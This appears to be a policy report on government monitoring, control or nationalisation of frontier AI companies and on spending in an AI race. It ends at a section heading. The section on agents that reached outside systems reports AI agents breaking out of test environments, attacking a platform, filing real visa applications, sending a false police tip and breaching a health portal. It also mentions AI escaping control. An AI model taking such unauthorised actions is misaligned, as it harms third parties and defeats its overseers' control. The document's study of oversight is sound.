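# How governments may monitor, control or take over advanced AI, and how much they could justify spending on it

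## What governments are deciding about advanced AI

Governments that expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become far more capable than people must decide how much control to take over the companies that build it and how much public money to commit to having it first. As of early December 2026, private investors still own the leading AI companies. The strongest of these are in the United States, whose government already tests some of their models before release and has temporarily held one back. It also owns shares in dozens of companies in other industries.

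Governments are deciding how much control to take over advanced AI and how much to spend on it. Both decisions depend on whether officials believe that whoever first builds much more capable AI will gain lasting power over everyone else. An official who believes this will find it hard to leave the technology to a company's board, or to name a sum that would be too much to spend on it. An official who expects AI to spread as electricity did, benefiting everyone without giving anyone a decisive advantage, has reason to control and spend less. Each decision also affects the other. A government that pays for a company's data centres will want a say in how the company uses them, and a government that seizes a company takes on bills that investors would otherwise have paid.

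### Frontier models and the companies behind them

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence at its release, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models. Training means running huge amounts of data through a program, on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the program's internal numbers (its weights) until it is useful.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, make the top-ranked models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a mix of coding, science, office work and general questions, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on 27 October with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model in the open-weight class, meaning models whose weights anyone may download, scored 46, though its developer had not yet published the weights. All three companies released new flagship models between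 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead with 65. First place can pass from one company to another within weeks, so a government that wants to be first needs a lead that lasts long enough to use.

States built the first atomic bombs, but companies are building advanced AI, partly because frontier models earn money while their successors are still in training. Anthropic took in $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 13 times the figure for a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Investors supply the rest of the money. Anthropic raised $81bn when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale on record according to The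 Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. By comparison, the US government had committed about $10bn to all its company shareholdings, according to a February estimate in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, likens frontier developers to heavy industry because they control land, grid capacity, gas turbines and computing power. A News reports that Anthropic alone has promised to pay about $895bn for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70bn due within twelve months.

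Skilled people are the other scarce input, and they can leave. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a Chinese developer that lost its best researchers after a takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Beijing also has far more leverage over private firms than Washington does. It therefore steers its companies through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and has little need to seize them.

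A company's value matters to any plan to buy it. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75tn at the end of its first trading day, according to The Business Times. The $1.3tn figure in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) probably leaves out shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. OpenAI's investors valued it at $1.25tn in November, less than the $1.5tn it had first sought, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Its sales were running at about $50bn a year at the end of that month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Google's AI laboratory has no separate price because it is part of a much larger business.

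### The range of state control

A government has several options between leaving AI companies alone and replacing them. It can monitor them, review their models before release, restrict what they sell, compel them to take certain actions, buy a stake in them, buy or seize them outright, or start its own AI project.

To monitor advanced AI, governments need to find out what a company trains, on how many chips, and what its safety tests show. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to report this kind of information. According to The Cairo Review, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise government orders and direct the allocation of goods for national defence. The Trump administration currently uses a voluntary accord. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed it agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside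 auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also aim to have an independent board committee check their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Review before release goes further, because officials get the model while the company can still change or withhold it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day window for reviewing covered frontier models, which are those the US government designates as having advanced cyber capabilities. The order created no licensing requirement, but The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now think the government expects them to give officials early access.

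Governments can stop a company from selling or releasing something, or compel it to supply something it would rather not. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. jhallard points out that presidents have used the Defense Production Act to redirect medical supplies during the COVID pandemic and to build up supplies of strategic minerals. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 raised the question of whether a president could also use the act to make a company supply an AI model.

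The U.S. government now owns part of many companies, though not yet of any frontier AI developer. CBS News reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has taken stakes. These stakes include 10% of the chip-maker Intel and a U.S. Steel "golden share", which carries a veto over certain company decisions. Kalash (2026) writes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the U.S. government a 5% stake, and that India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer it supports with public computing power.

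Full ownership is nationalisation in the usual sense, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its key assets. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American government to do this and pay the owners next to nothing. A state project would concentrate development in one organisation under government direction, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has forecast such a project for the United States.

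The size of a government's stake in an AI company may not match its control over the company's models. The small, non-voting stake that Kalash recommends would give a government less say over a model than American officials had over Fable 5 without owning any of the company that made it. Anyone judging a proposal therefore has to ask who would decide when a model is ready for release, because ownership alone may not determine that.

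### Control by steps, or all at once

Cheng and Katzke (2024) argued in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would move along this range gradually and probably stop before the end. They used "soft nationalisation" to mean growing state control over a company through rules, contracts, access and vetoes, without a transfer of ownership. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including customer checks, limits on computing power, security clearances for staff and government shareholdings, and expected officials to combine them as threats appeared.

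Cheng and Katzke concluded that the US government would turn to total nationalisation of advanced AI only as a last resort. They start from the fact that private American companies lead the field. They argue that AI models will become important to weapons, intelligence and economic stability, and that officials will want control because US governments have for decades treated the loss of technological superiority as unacceptable. Officials will want to control particular things, such as who may use a model to attack computer networks or whether China can obtain it, and lighter measures can achieve nearly all of this. A takeover would have far greater drawbacks. It would go against a long American preference for private competition and separate AI laboratories from companies that had built their whole strategy around them. Shareholders would lose heavily and would fight the takeover in court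 and in Congress.

Two years later some of these reasons look weaker and others stronger. Despite the preference for private competition, a Republican administration has built up 41 shareholdings, and it did so without approval from Congress, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute complained to CBS News. Size is a bigger obstacle than it was in 2024, when the argument referred to trillion-dollar companies such as Microsoft and Google, because Anthropic is now one too. According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalisation is already under way and advances more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. That fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence about where the process stops, since a government heading for a full takeover would probably begin with the same measures.

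Adam Thierer argues against such steps in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs, and that Washington should refuse the current calls too.

A reader who replied to Cheng and Katzke's post raised a different objection. He wrote that the obstacles to takeover are those one would list for an ordinary technology, and that the outcome depends on how frightened the government is. If it became convinced that AI might escape human control, or would shape the whole future of civilisation, he argued, it would find a way round the legal and financial problems. The result would be nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. The financial crisis of 2008 lends this some support, because the US government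 propped up hundreds of banks and other financial institutions that it would not have helped in a normal year. However, Congress had passed a law authorising that help, and legislators already understood that kind of danger.

The reply in defense of the paper was partly that government ownership would add little once the government controlled the uses it cared about. It was also that politicians worry about present threats and mostly do not plan for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. If politicians need several years to catch up with the researchers, they will try the lighter measures in the meantime, and whether those measures work will decide whether they go on to a takeover.

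The disagreement is largely about whether alarm will build slowly or suddenly. The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards heavier control. One of them, military dependence on frontier models, would grow over years. A Chinese breakthrough, a model that plainly crosses a danger threshold, or a training run that officials discover too late could change minds within days. Cheng and Katzke themselves allow for sudden change. In one of their scenarios, the government takes over a biotech start-up outright because its AI makes devastating bioweapons easy to design, though a start-up is much easier to absorb than a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

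Some members of Congress are increasingly alarmed about advanced AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it "is arriving". The White House is calmer, and on 3 December it repeated its view that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CNA.

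Since September 2026, an order has required US executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers whatever US law already counted as AI, according to the order's text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so an official US document about "Super Intelligence" may concern software as simple as a spam filter.

### The case for spending without limit

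The kind of alarm that could lead a government to take over AI could also be used to justify heavy spending on it. The argument assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If a state wins, its economy will grow so much that whatever it borrowed becomes trivial. If it loses, the winner will decide its future, and a smaller debt would not have earned it better treatment. Since the debt makes no difference in either case, the government should keep spending as long as another dollar raises its chance of winning at all.

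A state that does not want to rule others, and only fears that a rival will, can justify the same budget as one that wants to rule. The argument also holds when the odds are poor.

A little arithmetic shows where its force comes from. Write *p*(*x*) for the chance of winning after spending *x*, and *V* for the difference in value between winning and losing. Spending a further amount *d* is worthwhile as long as

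[*p*(*x* + *d*) − *p*(*x*)] × *V* > *d*.

If the prize, *V*, were worth $1,000tn (an invented figure), spending a further $1tn to raise the chance of winning from 50% to 51% would bring an expected gain of $10tn, so the government should spend it. If the next $1tn raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected gain is $1tn, which only matches the spending, and the government has reached its limit. Any finite *V* sets such a limit, provided that each extra trillion raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. If *V* is infinite, there is no limit, and any improvement in the odds, however small, justifies any sum.

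This argument assumes that the winner takes everything and keeps it, while the runner-up gets nothing. If a state that arrives six months late still enjoys most of the benefits, *V* shrinks to an ordinary number and the debt matters again. The debt also matters if the race continues for decades with no winner, an outcome the argument leaves out.

To be justified, public spending must also affect who wins the race to build advanced AI. It must pay for chips, power stations and researchers' time that would not otherwise have been available, but it could instead bid up the price of existing supplies or replace money that private investors were about to spend. Rivals must also not match the increase, because everyone would then pay more for the same chance of winning.

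A government can borrow only as long as investors are willing to buy its bonds, which the argument overlooks. Investors who accept the argument will know that a government may never repay them if it is defeated, so they have good reason to demand higher interest from the start.

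## Judging what control of advanced AI is worth to a state

A government can have good reasons to control advanced AI even if no country ever uses it to dominate the others. It may want better weapons, fewer accidents or a share of the profits, and each of these aims requires a different degree of control. Officials who don't distinguish between these aims may buy a company when a security rule would be enough, or write a rule when they need the power to stop a release.

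### What a government may want

Armed forces that want the best models need dependable access to them. They can normally get it through a contract, or through a legal power to compel supply if the company refuses. Only a government that wants a military model far more capable than any on sale has reason to build one itself.

To keep AI away from rivals, a government must regulate more than the AI companies, because a rival needs chips and may rent computing power abroad. Owning Anthropic, for example, would not prevent a Chinese company from training its own model. A government can limit chip exports, make data-centre owners check their customers and stop companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models.

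Protecting existing models from theft is hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe an influential five-level scale of security for AI developers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as able as the best people at every kind of thinking.) A developer at level five could withstand the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. Most observers place the companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to bring them to level four. Preventing theft therefore calls for binding security standards, vetted staff and help from intelligence agencies, and may call for state-run sites if companies cannot reach level five alone.

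To prevent accidents and misuse at home, officials need to test models and hold back the dangerous ones. Acting before release matters most for open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

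A government may also fear the company itself, because if advanced AI can let its holder overpower everyone else, that holder could as easily be a company as a state. The remedy is for the government to inspect the company and hold a veto over the largest training runs and the most powerful uses. It would have to secure both powers early, since a company already strong enough to defy the state would have little reason to accept them.

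Sharing the profits requires the least control, because taxes or non-voting shares bring in money without any say over the models.

Rulers may also want AI to keep themselves in power, by watching opponents or by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. They need direct command of the models to do this, free of courts and legislatures. They will probably claim one of the other motives instead. One way to test that claim is to propose that an independent body share control of the models. A ruler who wants AI to stay in power has much more reason to refuse than an official who wants safe models, because sharing control would defeat the ruler's purpose.

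| Motive | Control it calls for | What would justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Contracts, with a power to compel supply | A need for a model that nobody else has |
| Denying AI to rivals | Chip export rules, customer checks, limits on publishing weights | Widespread evasion |
| Protecting AI from theft | Security standards, vetted staff, help from intelligence agencies | Companies' failure to reach the top level of security |
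| Preventing accidents and misuse | Monitoring, tests before release, a power to hold models back | Models that are dangerous before any release |
| Keeping companies weaker than the state | Inspection, and a veto over the largest training runs and most powerful uses | A company that hides its work or defies the veto |
| Sharing the profits | Taxes or non-voting shares | Very little |
| Keeping the rulers in power | Direct command, free of courts and legislatures | Nothing: the motive has no public justification |

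Some of these motives conflict. A government that owns shares gains from every sale, including sales it ought to forbid for security reasons. A defence ministry impatient for a new model is a poor judge of whether the model is safe.

### How a lead could become decisive

Control would be worth far more than any of this if it brought a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds to the usual definition the condition that the state must be able to keep its position indefinitely. That condition should matter to a treasury because five years of supremacy are worth much less than permanent supremacy.

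The case for expecting such an advantage has five steps, and each has conditions of its own.

1. **AI takes over AI research.** AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. For this to continue, research must not get stuck waiting for human judgement, chips or slow experiments, and new ideas must not become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve.
2. **The leader pulls away.** A head start of months becomes a gap that would once have taken years to open. Rivals must be unable to copy, steal or independently develop the same abilities soon afterwards.
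3. **The leader turns its AI into power.** It gains new weapons, cyber operations and economic output. Factories and armed forces must absorb the inventions quickly, or software alone must be enough.
4. **Rivals cannot resist.** The new capabilities must overcome every defence, including nuclear weapons that could destroy the leader's cities.
5. **The leader acts in time.** It must do so before rivals catch up or sabotage its data centres, and it must still control its own AI.

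The argument is attractive because AI can multiply skilled work cheaply. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, imagines an AI system that can write a doctoral thesis in a month. A thousand copies could write a thousand theses in the same month and use the findings to improve the system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the possibility of a temporary lead becoming durable.

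### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

The early signs are real but hard to interpret. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the process may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, a condition nobody has yet observed.

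Measured AI progress has been fast and steady. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year. If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, that rate should be increasing.

However, the straight line shows only that help from AI has not yet visibly changed the pace. It does not rule out acceleration, because equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in usefulness to researchers, and AI may already be making up for problems that have become harder.

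Sceptics also expect diminishing returns. If each extra chip and page of training data adds less than the one before, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. People who expect a decisive lead reply that better algorithms could overcome this limit by getting more ability from the same chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that possibility but point out that gains from algorithms may run out too.

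In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance that a single system will surpass people in every kind of thinking at close to zero, even by 2041. He adds that AI companies, defence contractors and procurement officials gain from exaggerating the threat. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not show that the claims are false. A system might also give a state a decisive lead even if it excelled only at AI research, weapons design and cyberattacks.

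### How long a lead lasts

Chinese and open-weight models show how quickly followers catch up. The two groups overlap heavily because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of countries, AISI's tests, and *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

| Measured by | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
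| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese behind American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight behind closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight behind closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight behind closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber abilities through most of 2025, so its July figure showed that followers were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure does not suggest the gap has narrowed further, although the two organisations use different tests.

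How far a model lags behind others also depends on the length of the task. On short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier.

Other measures suggest the followers are closer or further behind. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for,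 as on public ones. A four-month gap on public tests would then be nearly eight months.

Even Epoch AI's figures support two different estimates of the lag. It equates the four-month gap with 8 index points, but at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to rise that far. An adviser who hears a single number for the lag should ask how the researchers calculated it.

All these figures compare models that outsiders could test, so a company that kept its best model to itself could be further ahead. But by late 2026 three American companies were still overtaking one another, and open-weight models remained only months behind. By contrast, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

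People who expect a decisive lead can accept all of these measurements. If AI research became ten times faster, a follower six months behind would lack advances that now take five years to achieve. A short lag is therefore less reassuring if research speeds up, because the same number of months would mean a much larger gap in ability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in ability would be decisive. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead, and its rivals could narrow the gap by stealing model weights or by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

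Whoever steals an AI model still needs enough chips and skilled people to run and improve it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that computing power may soon matter more to strategic advantage than scarce experts. If so, a state with far more chips could keep its lead even after a theft, because it could run many more copies of the same model.

### From better models to military power

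In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. This supports the claim that AI converts quickly into cyber power, but it weakens the claim that only the leader benefits, since GLM-5.3 trails the best American models by months.

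Research that a computer can check may go just as fast. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* estimates that, in minutes and for a few hundred dollars, AI agents could invent and test a thousand new methods for factoring large numbers. Much encryption depends on this problem being hard. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked. A computer can check a factoring method by multiplying the factors together, but engineers have to build and fire a new missile to test it.

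Physical weapons also need factories, materials and trained crews. Ding and Dafoe, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, conclude from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a state has, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

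Lindsay adds that AI can gather data and guide weapons, but people must still decide what a war is for and how much they will sacrifice to win it. The United States had an economy more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's and better technology in every field. It spent about $2.3tn there and left in 2021 without winning, because most wars are limited, and states lose the political will to fight them before they run out of weapons. Those who expect a decisive lead reply that a large enough advantage would make victory so easy that even a half-hearted effort would succeed. They may be right about a future war between states, but easier fighting would not by itself have given Afghanistan a government that could survive without American support.

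A richer economy also builds military power, but more slowly. The United States outlasted the Soviet Union partly because it could better afford to buy weapons and support allies for decades. AI could help a state in the same way without giving it a decisive advantage.

### Nuclear weapons and the last stretch

A state with much better conventional forces would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Optimists about AI's military value think it might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, stop every incoming missile, or use cyberattacks to disable the enemy's means of retaliation. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. AI might also make some nuclear forces easier to protect.

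The attacker has a harder task than the defender, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several of the attacker's cities and it could not rehearse the complete attack beforehand. A cautious leader might therefore hold back even if the attacker's AI predicted success.

The reply is that people cannot judge what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is a good reason not to put the chance of such a threat at zero, but it is no reason to put it high. If superintelligence is beyond human understanding, a defence ministry also has no grounds to predict that it will find every submarine.

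The faster AI improves itself, the larger the leader's advantage, but the less time its engineers have to make sure they still control the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a rapid acceleration could leave no state with a decisive advantage, because the AI might escape control. Rivals who see the acceleration coming would also have strong reasons to attack the data centres before it is complete.

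### Putting the steps together

Suppose an adviser gives each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

Someone who finds every step likely should therefore still expect the whole sequence to fail about five times in six.

That calculation goes wrong if the adviser judged each step separately, because the steps may share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be extremely powerful. If it does, each step has a 90% chance, and if it does not, each has 50%. Every step still averages 70%, but the chance of all five is now

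½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

If all five steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be the full 70%.

Links between the steps can also lower the result. For example, the first four steps could stay as they were while extremely powerful AI makes it harder to act in time and stay in control. The last step might then have a 50% chance if AI is extremely powerful and a 90% chance if it is not. Its average chance is still 70%, but the chance of all five steps falls to 19%. Five separate judgements of 70% are compatible with any overall chance from zero to 70%, so officials should ask for the chance of each step given the ones before it.

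A 17% chance of dominating the world, or of facing a rival that does, would still matter enormously, and a later section uses such odds to calculate a budget. But state control, like spending, is worth only what it adds to the odds. If the country would have a 17% chance with private companies in control and a 19% chance after a government takeover, the takeover is worth those two extra percentage points, minus the disruption it causes.

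### Signs of a wrong valuation

Officials are overvaluing control if they treat a lead on AI tests as a lead in war, or if they cannot name any finding that would lower their estimate. Relying mainly on threat assessments from companies that want contracts or lighter regulation is also a bad sign. Lindsay warns of governments that invest in AI at the expense of trained people, and that end up in long wars because they expected AI to win them. A government also overvalues ownership if it buys an AI company but leaves the company's model weights poorly protected, since a rival could steal them.

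Undervaluing control may be harder to notice, because it can look like prudence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has experience of it. A government is probably undervaluing control if its officials learn what a new model can do from the company's announcement, or if it has no staff able to test the model. It is also too relaxed if it assumes that followers will always be a few months behind and has not decided what it would do if Epoch AI's straight trend line began to steepen.

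## Monitoring the companies that build frontier models

Officials can use several kinds of evidence to learn what a new model can do before its developer announces it, from the chips a company buys to the accidents its models cause. Most of this evidence comes from the company itself, and each kind is incomplete.

### What a government can observe

Computing power is the easiest thing to see. A large data centre needs building permits, a huge electricity supply and chips from very few makers, so a company can hardly hide one. Officials can then estimate the biggest training run the site allows. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ calculations a second but averaging 40% of that speed. The run takes

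100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ calculations.

The same chips would need only three days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model needs its strictest rules. But this calculation shows only what the site could have done. From outside, chips training a model look much like chips answering customers' questions, and a company with better algorithms can train an equally capable model with less computation.

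Officials need the company's records to learn more about a training run, including how large it was and how the model performed along the way. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that required companies to report such information (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Federal officials now depend largely on what developers volunteer.

Testing a finished model can show directly that it has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one, because someone else may get more out of it with better instructions or tools. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are especially hard to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made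 while booking it.

Companies use their best models internally before they release them, and outsiders see almost nothing of this use. To monitor it, a government would need logs of what the AI agents did, or employees willing to talk. Thefts of models are also hard to count, because a company can report only the break-ins it notices. Intelligence agencies may know more about these thefts than the company, since they might find its stolen model on a rival's computers.

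Incident reports show how models behave in real conditions, which no test fully reproduces. But developers can report only the incidents they notice, and in 2026 they were often slow to notice them.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The main American arrangement for seeing models early is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which addresses only the danger of cyberattacks. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' abilities in cyber operations and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

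The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies as a covered frontier model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

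The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets it. Many summaries instead describe the period as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

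The White House abruptly postponed an earlier version of the order in late May (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences between that draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and it left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. Neither change removed a compulsory review. Pompilio (2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*) calls the signed text nearly identical to the draft that Politico published on 22 May, so if officials ever wrote a mandatory version, they had probably dropped it before then.

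The framework was due by 1 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* notes that Google, Microsoft and several other companies had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, but this does not show who has joined the framework since. In mid-November officials were still discussing tests before release, and participation was still voluntary.

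Another part of the order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share software flaws and coordinate repairs. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a system for receiving and patching such flaws that involves the Treasury and other departments. This may be the order's most immediate benefit, because defenders can use what they learn even if nobody delays a model's release. However, officials learn little about AI developers this way.

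The order only partly solves the problem of monitoring. A model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for early access. The government also might not see a model that its developer keeps for internal use, because the 30-day period depends on a planned release. The government can sometimes stop a release by other means, as it did with Fable 5, but only if it knows the model exists.

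### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly entered or interfered with outside systems while their developers were training or testing them. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment over the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form but filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October.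 In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. The article's author, who co-founded a security company, has a tally of their own that is above 80. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia after an agent breached a government health portal.

A review just before release would have come too late to prevent most of these incidents. Better logs and faster reports would have helped the victims more. The incidents also gave American officials a reason to watch training and testing, which they had mostly left to the companies until then.

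OpenAI responded in September with its own framework for reporting misalignment, behaviour that departs from what a model's developer or user intended. It also disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). A company's own framework is useful, but the company can still decide which incidents to report.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

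On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation.

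The companies added detail to the plan when they met officials on 3 December. They will announce by the end of the year how they intend to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, and they will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. These promises address the incidents of 2026 more directly than the June order does. But each company will hire its own auditor, and as of early November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their word, according to the Associated Press.

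On 4 October, Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the executive branch's new term for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

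Under its charter, the task force must review the risks of AI and how the government learns of incidents, and recommend improvements under existing powers. The charter leaves industry with the main responsibility for managing the risks. Clayton also sees keeping the United States ahead as the task force's job. "The risk of not being first is high," he said. If a safety report gave a good reason to slow an American company down, he would have to weigh that reason against the aim of staying ahead.

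The task force adopted the charter at its first meeting on 15 October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The White House said no new laws or rules came up, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

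The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, but sources disagree about when that period began. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) counts from Trump's announcement, which makes the recommendations due on 1 February 2027, while Stan counts from the adoption of the charter, which makes them due on 12 February. The task force can extend its work. Neither its recommendations nor the science advisers' report appears to have come out by early December.

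### Getting companies to report their failures

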